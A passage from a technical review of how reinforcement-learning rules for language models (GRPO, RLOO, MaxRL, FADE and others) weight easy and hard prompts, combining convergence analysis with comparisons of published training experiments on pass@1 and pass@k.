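No multiplier can beat this bound, and a multiplier c(p) attains it only if it is proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is GRPO's multiplier. The starting and target pass rates change only the constant of proportionality.

For any method, the final time is the product of two integrals, the unscaled time and the original total weight, because scaling the total weight to 1 multiplies the time by the original total. The table gives both integrals for a path from 0.1 to 0.9 with β = 1. Linear-R is the Linear-REINFORCE rule from the previous section, and Sqrt-R is another rule from the same paper.

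| Method | Multiplier before scaling | Total weight | Unscaled updates | Updates at equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 1.855 | 1.855 | 3.44 |
| RLOO | 1 | 0.800 | 4.394 | 3.52 |
| Sqrt-R | 1/(p√(1−p)) | 2.982 | 1.265 | 3.77 |
| Linear-R | 1/p | 2.197 | 2.197 | 4.83 |

GRPO reaches the target only about 2 per cent sooner than RLOO, too small a difference to justify choosing between them. Linear-R takes 40 per cent longer than GRPO because it uses much of its budget at low pass rates and slows down near the target.

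### Fewest rollouts

An update on a hard prompt costs more than the first calculation allows, because the algorithm generates about 1/p rollouts for each success. Heckel and colleagues therefore charge 1/p for each unit of update time, which adds a factor of p to the denominator:

T = β ∫ dp / (p²(1−p) · c(p))

The same inequality now gives a lower bound of β · (∫ dp/(p√(1−p)))². The best multiplier is 1/(p√(1−p)), which is Sqrt-R. Its effective weight, √(1−p), is largest for the hardest prompts. The next table covers a path from 0.03 to 0.9, again with β = 1.

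| Method | Total weight | Unscaled rollout cost | Rollout cost at equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sqrt-R | 4.223 | 4.223 | 17.8 |
| Linear-R | 3.401 | 5.673 | 19.3 |
| GRPO | 2.150 | 10.706 | 23.0 |
| RLOO | 0.870 | 37.896 | 33.0 |

These differences are larger, with GRPO needing 29 per cent more rollouts than Sqrt-R and RLOO needing 85 per cent more. The result fits the authors' training runs, in which rules favouring hard prompts helped models that started with pass rates near zero but made little difference to models that already solved a third of the problems.

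A fifth rule in the paper, Uniform-R, fits this analysis less well. Its multiplier is 1/(p(1−p)), which gives every prompt the same effective weight. Its two integrals are the same as Linear-R's but in reverse order, so its rollout requirement is also 19.3. By this measure it should clearly beat GRPO, but in one of the paper's training runs it levelled off at about the same accuracy as GRPO.

### When the 1/p cost applies

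Counting 1/p rollouts per update suits an algorithm that samples until it gets a success and then stops. Most training runs instead use a fixed group size. At p = 0.5, the formula gives two rollouts per update, but a run with groups of eight still generates eight.

A fixed group size calls for a different charge. Suppose the algorithm makes a full update whenever a group of eight contains a success, and none otherwise. Each update then costs 1/(1 − (1−p)^8) groups on average. This is close to 1/(8p) for very hard prompts and close to 1 for the rest. With this cost and the same budget rule, the numbers of groups needed to reach 0.9 are:

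| Method | Starting at 0.03 | Starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 6.1 | 23 |
| Sqrt-R | 6.4 | 15 |
| RLOO | 7.4 | 118 |
| Linear-R | 8.4 | 20 |

GRPO is now slightly ahead of Sqrt-R for a prompt that starts at a pass rate of 0.03. Sqrt-R is ahead only when the starting pass rate is about 0.01 or lower. The argument for favouring hard prompts therefore holds only for prompts the model almost never solves, and larger groups narrow that range.

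Small groups also cap the multiplier, which matters most for these prompts. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO's average signal shrinks in proportion to p as p approaches 0, whereas under the large-group formula it shrinks only in proportion to √p. When successes are very rare, GRPO therefore behaves like RLOO with a higher learning rate.

Phan and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast GRPO can raise the pass rate on one prompt with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The pass rate stays at p₀ until a group contains both answers, so with b rollouts per visit GRPO needs at least 1/(b·p₀) visits on average to reach any higher target. For p₀ = 0.001 and b = 8, that is 125 visits, or 1,000 rollouts. The same reasoning applies to any rule that skips failed groups, however large its multiplier. When the model fails, their own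 method shows it part of a reference solution as a hint, then trains it to give the resulting correct answer without the hint. The expected number of visits then grows only with log(1/p₀), provided that strong enough hints produce a success with at least some fixed probability.

### Other budgets

Heckel and colleagues note that one could fix the total effective weight, ∫ c(p)·p(1−p) dp, instead of the total multiplier. They state that this would not change the main conclusion: counting updates favours a symmetric weighting, and counting rollouts favours one that gives more weight to hard prompts. That is correct, but the best weightings change. Uniform-R then needs the fewest updates, and a multiplier of 1/(p^1.5 · (1−p)) needs the fewest rollouts. This multiplier rises even faster than Sqrt-R's as p falls.

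The other four methods stay in the same order. From 0.1 to 0.9, the update times become 0.64 for Uniform-R, 0.65 for GRPO, 0.69 for both RLOO and Sqrt-R (RLOO very slightly lower), and 0.88 for Linear-R. From 0.03 to 0.9, rollout use is 2.4 for the new optimum, 2.6 for both Sqrt-R and Linear-R (Sqrt-R slightly lower), 3.9 for GRPO and 6.1 for RLOO.

The ranking also depends on the endpoint of the weight budget. For their plots, Heckel and colleagues fix the total weight from p₀ to 1. When the target is only 0.9, this penalises GRPO and Sqrt-R, whose multipliers grow without limit near 1. With this endpoint and a starting pass rate of 0.1, RLOO reaches 0.9 in 3.96 updates, compared with 4.60 for Sqrt-R and 4.63 for GRPO, and GRPO does not overtake RLOO until a pass rate of about 0.98. The rollout result is less sensitive to the endpoint. Starting from 0.03, Linear-R and Sqrt-R need 19.9 and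 20.6, well below GRPO's 29.9 and RLOO's 36.8.

All these budgets let a method use less weight at one pass rate so that it can use more at another. In practice, the limit may apply to each update, because one step that is too large can damage the model. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derive a critical step size that depends on the success rate and the length of the answers. Training converges below this size, and performance collapses above it. They also show that a fixed learning rate can leave the success rate below 100 per cent.

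With a separate limit at each pass rate, the fastest method takes the largest permitted step everywhere, so the compute needed for rollouts does not affect the best multiplier. If the limit is on the change in log-odds, the best multiplier is constant, as in RLOO. If the limit is on the KL divergence between successive models, the best multiplier is GRPO's, because a small step has a divergence of about ½ · p(1−p) · (c(p)/β)², and only GRPO's multiplier keeps this the same at every pass rate.

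| What the comparison limits | Fewest updates | Fewest rollouts, at 1/p each |
|---|---|---|
| Total multiplier over the path | GRPO | Sqrt-R |
| Total effective weight over the path | Uniform-R | 1/(p^1.5 · (1−p)) |
| KL divergence of each update | GRPO | GRPO |
| Log-odds change of each update | RLOO | RLOO |

Hard-prompt weighting therefore has an advantage in this model only if training can tolerate larger steps at low pass rates in exchange for smaller ones later.

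In the worked examples, with β = 1 and the budget for the path from 0.03 to 0.9, one full Sqrt-R update would take a prompt's pass rate from 0.03 to 0.99. The smooth equation is accurate only for a much larger β, which multiplies all the times by the same factor. The times are therefore useful for ranking methods, but they do not predict how many updates or rollouts a real run needs. At β = 1, the equation predicts that Sqrt-R needs 58 rollouts to go from 0.001 to 0.9, although the first success alone takes an average of 1,000. The predicted number is so low because the equation allows a small fraction of an update to use the same fraction of the rollouts.

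### Plain gradient steps

A different kind of update changes the speed as well. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, also model a single prompt, but they let the update follow the ordinary gradient of one parameter, the log-odds of success. This gradient contains its own factor of p(1−p). GRPO's speed becomes (p(1−p))^1.5 instead of √(p(1−p)), and for a general multiplier

dp/dt = η · c(p) · (p(1−p))²

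where η is the learning rate. Learning is now much slower at both ends. The failure rate under GRPO falls in proportion to 1/t² late in training and never reaches zero in finite time.

Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to this equation, with the original limit on the total multiplier, again shows that Uniform-R needs the fewest updates and 1/(p^1.5 · (1−p)) the fewest rollouts. With η = 1, raising the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 19.3 updates with Uniform-R, 19.8 with GRPO and 21.3 with RLOO. The choice between a symmetric and a hard-leaning weighting still depends on whether one counts updates or rollouts, but GRPO's exact optimality depends on the proximal update that Heckel and colleagues assume. Real training changes shared network parameters, usually with an optimiser such as AdamW that rescales gradients, so it matches neither idealised update.

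Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 independent prompts with plain gradient steps and finite groups. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. At the same learning rate, however, GRPO's step is at least twice as large for every mixed group, so the gap may reflect step size as much as weighting. DAPO's resampling was even faster per update but needed 3.5 times as many samples, so counting time in updates can give a very different result from counting it in samples.

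*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* gives a separate argument for GRPO's speed, based on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. An algorithm can safely take larger steps where curvature is low. For a simplified model with one correct answer per prompt, the paper proves that a prompt's curvature is at most proportional to p(1−p). Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the steps on prompts with low curvature. The resulting convergence bound is tighter than the one for unnormalised updates if 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards is below 1, and this product fell to 0.47 in a run with a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the bound is on how soon the gradient becomes small, and a prompt with a pass rate near 0 already has a small gradient, so the result does not guarantee that GRPO solves hard prompts sooner.

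### Prompts that affect one another

All the calculations so far treat each prompt as if it had its own model. The curvature argument initially relies on a similar assumption, that the gradients of different prompts are at right angles. In the same paper's measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this was nearly true at the start of training but no longer true by the end. The paper therefore adds a variant that samples prompts in proportion to their reward standard deviation. The convergence proof for this variant does not need the assumption.

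*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* links prompts directly through shared solution strategies. The model picks strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves prompt x with probability q_xj, so the prompt's pass rate p is the sum of w_j · q_xj over all strategies. An update on any prompt changes the w_j and therefore the pass rates of other prompts. No equation in p alone can describe such a prompt, because two prompts with the same pass rate may depend on different strategies.

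Transfer from other prompts can make the wait for a first success much shorter than 1/p₀. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses problems that require a chain of steps and get harder as the chain gets longer. For a nearly random model, the gradient becomes exponentially small beyond a critical length, so training on long chains alone stalls. With a smooth mixture of lengths, the paper proves that training converges in polynomial time through what it calls a relay effect. Shorter problems keep providing a gradient while the next longer ones become learnable. The fastest way to raise a hard prompt's pass rate may therefore be to train on somewhat easier prompts first, which a calculation for a single prompt does not take into account.

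## Experiments that change only the weight on the same prompts

A direct way to test a weighting is to train the same model on the same prompts several times, changing only the multiplier c(p). Heckel and colleagues did this in four set-ups that differ mainly in how often the model succeeds at the start. Two started with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and solved almost none of the problems. The other two started with a model that earlier fine-tuning had made competent. Rules that favour hard prompts raised final accuracy in the first two set-ups and made no difference in the other two.

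### Starting from almost no successes

The clearest gain came in a set-up called TinyZero. Heckel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, on multiplication and on countdown puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 952 from 3, 6, 25, 50, 75 and 100. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, and pass@1 on the test problems started at about 0.025.

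The comparison covered six rules, five of which appeared in the previous section. The sixth, Plateau-R, gives every prompt with a pass rate below 0.5 an effective weight of 0.5 and follows GRPO at higher pass rates. The shares below again assume three prompts and very large groups.

| Rule | Effective weight | Shares at 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 (%) | Final pass@1 on TinyZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-R | 1−p | 60 / 33 / 7 | about 0.80 |
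| Sqrt-R | √(1−p) | 48 / 36 / 16 | about 0.80 |
| Plateau-R | 0.5 below p = 0.5, then √(p(1−p)) | 38 / 38 / 23 | about 0.80 |
| Uniform-R | 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 | about 0.74 |
| GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | 27 / 45 / 27 | about 0.74 |
| RLOO | p(1−p) | 21 / 58 / 21 | about 0.74 |

All six rules performed similarly until about step 150 to 200, when pass@1 was around 0.74. GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R then levelled off, while the other three kept improving. The six-point gain removes nearly a quarter of the remaining errors. Three independent runs of Linear-R gave similar curves.

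The convergence analysis suggests that the curves should separate early, because hard-prompt weighting saves the most effort while a prompt's pass rate is near zero, but in the experiment they separated late. Heckel and colleagues attribute the late gain to the many prompts that still had very low pass rates at step 220, to which GRPO and RLOO give little weight. The single-prompt calculation may well be right about each of these prompts, but it cannot predict when they will start to limit the average.

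Uniform-R gives hard prompts a larger share of the weight than GRPO does, but it finished no higher. It also raises the weight of easy prompts. If 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, the one wrong rollout gets an advantage of −16 under Uniform-R, compared with −3.9 under GRPO and Plateau-R and −1 under Linear-R. Large updates based on single failures may have cancelled the benefit of the extra weight on hard prompts. Linear-R did well even though it gives a single correct rollout out of 16 an advantage of 15, so large updates based on single successes did no comparable harm.

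The second set-up used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B base model, whose pass@1 started at 1.3 per cent. Plateau-R finished slightly ahead of GRPO with batches of 128 and 256 prompts. The GRPO baseline was strong here, because Heckel and colleagues copied a configuration whose step size other researchers had tuned for GRPO, and they matched its published performance.

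### Starting from a competent model

In the third set-up, Heckel and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems with 12,000 training examples. Pass@1 on 500 test problems rose from 0.38 to between 0.53 and 0.56 under every rule. In the fourth, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on a stronger model's reasoning, on the maths problems released with DAPO. Its score rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 under all the rules they compared.

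By step 90 of the MATH run, almost no prompts had a measured pass rate just above zero, so a hard-prompt rule had few rare successes to amplify. The null result doesn't rule out a gain of two or three points, because a single score near 0.55 on 500 test problems has a standard error of about two points. The test also measured only pass@1, and later experiments found much larger effects on pass@k.

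### The penalty on failed groups

Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R also penalise groups in which every rollout failed, whereas GRPO skips them. Each rollout in such a group gets an advantage of −1 under Linear-R and Sqrt-R and −0.5 under Plateau-R. The TinyZero comparison therefore changed both the weight on prompts and the treatment of groups with no successful rollouts.

Heckel and colleagues separated the effects of the weighting and the penalty by running Plateau-R on TinyZero without the penalty. Training became less stable and the final score fell. A smaller step size restored stability but not the score. Plateau-R without the penalty still beat GRPO, so the weighting and the penalty each appear to explain part of the gain. The ablation covered only this weighting rule and this task.

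As with Linear-R, the penalty hardly changes the average weight. With 16 rollouts, it raises Plateau-R's multiplier on the hardest prompts only from 8 to 8.5. The penalty probably works through the individual updates, which push the model away from answers it has just tried. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found that a surplus of negative advantages raises entropy, which is one way such updates could keep a model exploring.

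Penalties can also do harm. At the start of training in the GSM8K set-up, at least 81 per cent of groups would have contained no success, and the penalty dominated the gradient. Heckel and colleagues had to switch the penalty off for the first 50 steps with the larger batch and the first 100 with the smaller one.

MaxRL and Linear-R use identical advantages except in failed groups, which MaxRL skips. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that skipping these groups was simpler and performed better, which is the opposite of what another team concluded. The two findings come from different models and tasks, and nobody has yet shown why they disagree.

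The TinyZero experiments also tested two other variants. One kept the average weighting of Linear-R but learned only from correct rollouts, as in rejection sampling, and did much worse. Two algorithms with the same objective, log p, can therefore perform very differently. The other variant multiplied GRPO's weight by 1−p, which imitates the sampling rule of Kimi k1.5 and gives failed groups no update. It did worse than the other rules that favour hard prompts.

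That second variant is also a special case of F-GRPO, which Plyusov and colleagues proposed in 2026. According to Decugis and colleagues' catalogue of weightings, F-GRPO multiplies GRPO's effective weight by (1−p)^γ, and the TinyZero variant corresponds to γ = 1. CoDaPO is another method for strengthening the signal from hard prompts, but it combines its difficulty weight with a term for the model's confidence, so a gain could come from either part.

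### MaxRL over longer training

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests MaxRL's multiplier, 1/p capped by the group size, in settings that range from image classification to mathematical reasoning. The image test used ImageNet and a classifier that had to choose among many classes and started with a pass rate of about 0.1 per cent. REINFORCE with the group mean subtracted, which is equivalent to Dr. GRPO, made no meaningful progress. GRPO improved as the number of rollouts grew but stayed behind MaxRL, which came close to exact maximum-likelihood training with 1,024 or more rollouts per image.

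This test gives limited evidence about how to balance easy and hard examples. At the start, all images had nearly the same pass rate, so every rule weighted them nearly equally. The rules differed mainly in the size of the whole update. With enough rollouts, a multiplier of 1/p makes the first updates about 1,000 times as large as a multiplier of 1 does. The training used stochastic gradient descent, which does not correct for this difference, and the researchers tried learning rates only up to ten times the standard value. REINFORCE may therefore have failed partly because its steps were too small.

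The maze experiments are closer to reasoning. The researchers trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to find paths through 17-by-17 mazes, after a brief supervised phase that taught it the output format. They had a million different mazes, so the model could train for a long time with little repetition. Over 9,000 steps, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per prompt beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

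To test what happens when data are scarce, the researchers also trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small open model from Hugging Face, on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the training set, with 128 rollouts per prompt. The table shows the final results of this run and of a maze run that used less compute, with 20,000 steps. PKPO is a method that maximises pass@k directly, here with k = 16.

| Task and measure | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | PKPO | MaxRL |
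|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, pass@1 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| Mazes, pass@16 | 41.3 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 92.2 |
| Mazes, pass@256 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 77.9 | 94.3 |
| GSM8K, pass@1 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 33.2 |
| GSM8K, pass@16 | 40.1 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 60.3 |
| GSM8K, pass@1024 | 48.8 | 51.6 | 75.9 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, the choice of weighting rule changed pass@1 by a few points and pass@1024 by more than 30 points. The GRPO and RLOO models lost much of the base model's coverage during the long training, while the MaxRL model's pass@k stayed above the base model's for a large part of it. In the mazes, GRPO scored nearly the same with 256 attempts as with one, because for almost every maze the model rarely changed its answer between attempts, whether that answer was right or wrong.

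PKPO's results show that an objective can be a poor guide to the outcome of a long run. Zheng's calculation showed that the multiplier derived from pass@16, which PKPO uses, is the best one for improving pass@16 in a single small step. After thousands of steps, however, MaxRL had the higher pass@16 on both tasks. PKPO's weight falls steeply once a prompt becomes moderately easy, so it may stop reinforcing prompts before the model solves them reliably. MaxRL still gives a prompt at p = 0.5 half the effective weight of the hardest prompts.

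MaxRL's advantage on GSM8K again appeared late. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, when GRPO was ahead, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. MaxRL eventually reached a higher peak than either, so its lead was not due only to the other models getting worse.

The largest of these experiments trained the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 maths prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. On four maths benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as the MaxRL models to reach the same coverage.

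MaxRL produced at least one correct rollout for a larger fraction of the training prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted as training went on, which may explain the extra coverage. In the GSM8K run, GRPO and RLOO pushed the pass rates of individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread over the range. A broad spread preserves coverage, but it also means that the model solves many prompts only some of the time, which is a disadvantage if users see only one answer.

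### How strongly to favour hard prompts

Decugis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested intermediate degrees of emphasis on larger models. They multiplied Dr. GRPO's advantage by (1−p)^(α−1), where α is a setting that the developer chooses. The effective weight becomes

p(1−p)^α

and reaches its maximum at

p = 1/(1+α)

They call this pass rate the focus. It is 0.5 for α = 1 (Dr. GRPO), 0.33 for α = 2 and 0.25 for α = 3. They also rescaled the weights so that the maximum stayed at 0.25 for every α, which removed one source of the step-size differences that affect other comparisons.

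With α = 2 the multiplier is proportional to 1−p, so the rule maximises pass@2. The three example prompts, with p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, get 38, 58 and 4 per cent of the effective weight. Compared with Dr. GRPO, the rule shifts weight from the easy prompt to the hard one and leaves the middle prompt's share unchanged.

The programming experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, after supervised training on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter programming model. The researchers drew on a pool of 25,000 competitive programming problems, removing easy ones for the larger model so that both models would start at a similar level of difficulty. They tested on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on AIME, a US mathematics competition that was not used in the reinforcement learning.

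| Model and rule | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench v6, pass@100 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 | 81.4 |
| 7B, α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 41.8 | 77.9 |
| 32B, Dr. GRPO | 62.0 | 83.7 | 58.4 | 94.9 |
| 32B, α = 2 | 61.2 | 82.9 | 41.2 | 91.7 |

Moving the focus from 0.5 to 0.33 improved both programming measures by about three points on the 7B model but improved neither on the 32B model. The rule also helped the 7B model more on LiveCodeBench v5, an older version of the programming benchmark, raising pass@1 by 3.7 points, compared with 0.6 points on the 32B model.

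On the smaller model, Decugis and colleagues compared scores once they had levelled off, which took 20,000 steps for Dr. GRPO and 50,000 for α = 2. This is a fair comparison of the scores each rule can eventually reach, but α = 2 took 2.5 times as many steps to reach its better score.

The AIME results do not fit the usual expectation that weighting hard prompts lowers pass@1 and raises coverage. On the 7B model, pass@1 rose and pass@100 fell. On the 32B model, pass@1 fell by 17 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025, although the same model did about as well as Dr. GRPO on programming. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference in pass@100 can come from a single problem. The large drops in pass@1 are harder to dismiss, but they come from one training run, and the experiments do not identify the cause.

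Decugis and colleagues tried several weightings on LiveCodeBench with the 7B model and found the best pass@100 when the focus was between 0.25 and 0.4, which corresponds to α between 1.5 and 3 in their own family of rules. They calculate that, for pass rates from 0.05 to 0.5, MaxRL behaves like α = 2.7 with groups of eight and α = 3.6 with groups of 16. Small groups thus keep MaxRL close to this moderate range, even though its theoretical weight is highest for the hardest prompts.

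A more extreme rule, a pass@8 method whose effective weight peaks at about p = 0.11, scored 33.8 on pass@1 and 61.1 on pass@100, both below Dr. GRPO. It also scored below Dr. GRPO on pass@10, which is close to the quantity it maximises. These results do not prove that a peak at 0.11 is too low, because the method also makes no use of wrong rollouts and updates the model on a group of eight only if exactly one rollout succeeds. Even at the most favourable pass rate, that happens in only 39 per cent of groups. The range from 0.25 to 0.4 is a rough guide, because it comes from a comparison that includes such rules.

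### The effect on the pass@k curve

For software engineering, Decugis and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 4,522 tasks in which the model edits a code repository over as many as 128 turns. They measured coverage on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, and summarised how it grows with the number of attempts by a slope b:

1 − pass@k ∝ k^(−b)

A larger b means the share of unsolved problems falls faster with extra attempts. The slope b was 0.39 for the base model, 0.34 after training with Dr. GRPO, 0.37 with MaxRL and 0.39 with α = 2. If the power law held exactly, ten times as many attempts would reduce the share of unsolved problems to 41 per cent of its previous size at b = 0.39, and to 46 per cent at b = 0.34.

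To explain the difference, they followed each prompt's log-odds of success through training and fitted a straight line:

log-odds after = Λ + ν · log-odds before + noise

Λ is a gain that all prompts share. If ν is 1, easy and hard prompts gain equally in log-odds. If ν is above 1, the gap between them widens and the slope falls to roughly b/ν. For Dr. GRPO, the fitted ν was 1.23. Suppose the shared gain raises a prompt from p = 0.5 to 0.74. With ν = 1.23, a prompt at 0.01 would stay at 0.01, and a prompt at 0.001 would fall to about 0.0006. With ν = 1, the same gain would raise them to 0.028 and 0.003.

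The effective weight predicts most of this pattern. Decugis and colleagues assumed that a prompt's log-odds rise in proportion to its effective weight, as they do under plain gradient steps on independent prompts. Most of the prompts have success rates below Dr. GRPO's focus of 0.5, so the easier prompts are nearer the focus and their log-odds rise faster. Without fitting any parameters to the result, the assumption gives ν = 1.19 for Dr. GRPO, close to the measured 1.23. For α = 2 and MaxRL, the measured ν was about 1 or slightly below.

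A weighting rule that leaves the slope unchanged does not necessarily produce a better model. Dr. GRPO had the largest shared gain Λ, which raises pass@k at every k, while the other two rules had smaller but more even gains. Which model solves more problems depends on the number of attempts. The slope also does not show which weighting is best for pass@1. Uniform-R should preserve the slope exactly because it gives every prompt the same effective weight, but on TinyZero its pass@1 was no better than GRPO's.

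On SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks the model never trained on and from 0.44 to 0.74 on the training tasks. The model also did as well on training prompts it was seeing for the first time as on those it had seen before. Most of the improvement on a given prompt therefore came from updates on other prompts. A prompt's own weight still matters, but mainly through its effect on what the model learns in general.

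### Moving the emphasis during training

The best prompts to emphasise may change as the model improves. Decugis and colleagues argue that early in a run, hard prompts are at the edge of what the model can learn, but the prompts still unsolved later are often faulty or out of reach. With a fixed emphasis on hard prompts, noise would then make up a growing share of each update. On the software tasks, the share of groups with no success under Dr. GRPO stopped falling after step 200, at about 24 per cent.

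Their scheduler, Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy (FADE), therefore keeps a running average p̂ of the pass rate over recent batches and sets

α = (1−p̂)/p̂

This places the focus at p̂ itself. With an average pass rate of 0.2, α is 4, and prompts with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get 68, 32 and less than 1 per cent of the effective weight. At an average of 0.5, the rule becomes Dr. GRPO. Above 0.5, it shifts weight toward easier prompts. With an average of 0.75, α is one third and the shares are 11, 44 and 46 per cent. FADE also increases the weight of wrong rollouts when entropy falls below a target.

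On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, FADE beat Dr. GRPO and α = 2 at every number of attempts. The 7B model trained with FADE scored 40.7 on pass@1 and 68.2 on pass@100, and the 32B model scored 63.1 and 85.3. FADE also levelled off sooner than α = 2, after 30,000 steps instead of 50,000 on the 7B model and 15,000 instead of 17,500 on the 32B model. On AIME 2024, the 32B model trained with FADE reached a pass@1 of 64.6, above Dr. GRPO and far above α = 2.

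It is unclear how much the moving focus contributed. The smooth curve that Decugis and colleagues fitted to α in the 7B run falls only from 2.0 to 1.92, which moves the focus from about 0.33 to 0.34. On this model, FADE was therefore close to a fixed α = 2 with an added adjustment for entropy. In their ablations, removing the entropy term led to a collapse in entropy, and removing the difficulty term reduced coverage. The drop in coverage supports favouring hard prompts, but it does not show that the emphasis has to change over time.

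TinyZero seems to conflict with this result, since weighting hard prompts helped there only later in training. The two results are compatible if the prompts left unsolved are of different kinds. A model that already solves most countdown puzzles probably has the skills it needs for the rest, so giving them extra weight can help. In a large set of programming tasks, the unsolved problems may include some that have faulty tests or are far too hard for the model. A low pass rate alone does not distinguish prompts that need more training from prompts the model will never solve.

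### Keeping weight on easy prompts

Experiments that raise only the weight of easy prompts are much rarer. Liao and colleagues designed MCPO to protect prompts the model has mastered. As discussed earlier, though, part of the forgetting they measured is a selection effect. Decugis and colleagues list two objectives that favour easy prompts, p^α/α and −log(1−p), but their benchmark tables include no results for either.

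Those tables do include a rule that keeps weight at both ends. It scales the advantage of correct rollouts by 1−p and that of wrong rollouts by p. The largest updates then come from rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. By the general rule of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the multiplier is

c(p) = (1−p)² + p²

It is symmetric and gives the three example prompts 27, 46 and 27 per cent of the effective weight, almost exactly the same shares as GRPO. Under α = 2, the easy prompt gets only 4 per cent.

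On the 7B model, this two-sided rule nearly matched α = 2 on LiveCodeBench v6, scoring 40.0 against 40.3 on pass@1 and 64.9 against 66.0 on pass@100. Its scores levelled off after 20,000 steps instead of 50,000. On the 32B model, it had the highest single-attempt scores of any rule tested, with 70.3 on AIME 2024 and 58.7 on AIME 2025. Dr. GRPO scored 58.4 and 46.1, and α = 2 scored 41.2 and 27.4.

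These are the strongest results in the study for keeping weight on easy prompts, and the benefit is in pass@1, as one would expect. However, the rule also changes the balance between positive and negative updates within each prompt, so the results don't isolate the effect of prompt weight. A comparison with plain GRPO, which has nearly the same prompt weights but balanced updates, would help separate the two effects, but the results tables do not include it.

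### Why the studies disagree

The next table compares rules that favour hard prompts with the baseline in the same experiment. Changes are in percentage points.

| Experiment | Starting pass@1 | Comparison | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | Plateau-R and GRPO | slight gain | not reported |
| TinyZero, Qwen2.5-3B | 2.5% | Linear-R and GRPO | +6 | not reported |
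| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | α = 2 and Dr. GRPO | +2.9 | +3.5 (k = 100) |
| GSM8K, SmolLM2-360M | below 28% | MaxRL and GRPO | +3.9 | +34.6 (k = 1,024) |
| DAPO maths, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 30% | several rules and GRPO | no clear difference | not reported |
| LiveCodeBench v6, CWM 32B | 38% | α = 2 and Dr. GRPO | −0.8 | −0.8 (k = 100) |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | several rules and GRPO | no clear difference | not reported |

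Differences in starting level account for much of the disagreement about pass@1. All four experiments that began below 30 per cent showed some gain, while none of the three that began between about 30 and 40 per cent did. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments also differ in model size, task and length of training. Training one model from several starting levels on the same task would isolate the effect, but Heckel and colleagues, for example, did not do this.

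The choice of measure matters at least as much. Heckel and colleagues found no benefit for competent models, but they looked only at pass@1. On the Qwen3 models in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, differences in pass@1 were also often small, while differences in coverage were large. A null result on pass@1 is therefore weak evidence about pass@k. Longer training may widen the gap further. The 34.6-point difference on GSM8K came after 50 passes through the same problems, which gives GRPO ample time to lose coverage.

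Few of the experiments measure how much results vary between training runs. Heckel and colleagues repeated Linear-R three times on TinyZero but show no repeats for the baselines. Decugis and colleagues compute their error ranges by resampling a trained model's answers, which leaves out variation between training runs. A six-point gap that persists across repeats of one rule is fairly convincing, but most of the 32B programming results are not, because they are gaps of only one or two points between single runs.

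Differences between weightings are also hard to interpret when almost any training raises a model's score. Heckel and colleagues avoided Qwen models on MATH because earlier work had found that these models improve on it even with random rewards. The largest MaxRL runs used Qwen3 models and were tested partly on a subset of MATH, although the coverage gains also appeared on other tests.

Baseline tuning was also uneven. Heckel and colleagues tried up to three step sizes in some experiments and used a larger one for RLOO than for the other rules on TinyZero. The maze experiments used the same learning rate for every rule. MaxRL gives a lone success among 128 rollouts an advantage of 127, compared with about 11 under GRPO, so the same learning rate may not suit both. An optimiser such as AdamW removes much of a constant difference in scale, but it cannot remove one that changes as pass rates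 rise. Some of the reported gains may therefore come from the size of the updates rather than from how the rules distribute them among prompts.

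## Experiments that train on an easy or a hard subset

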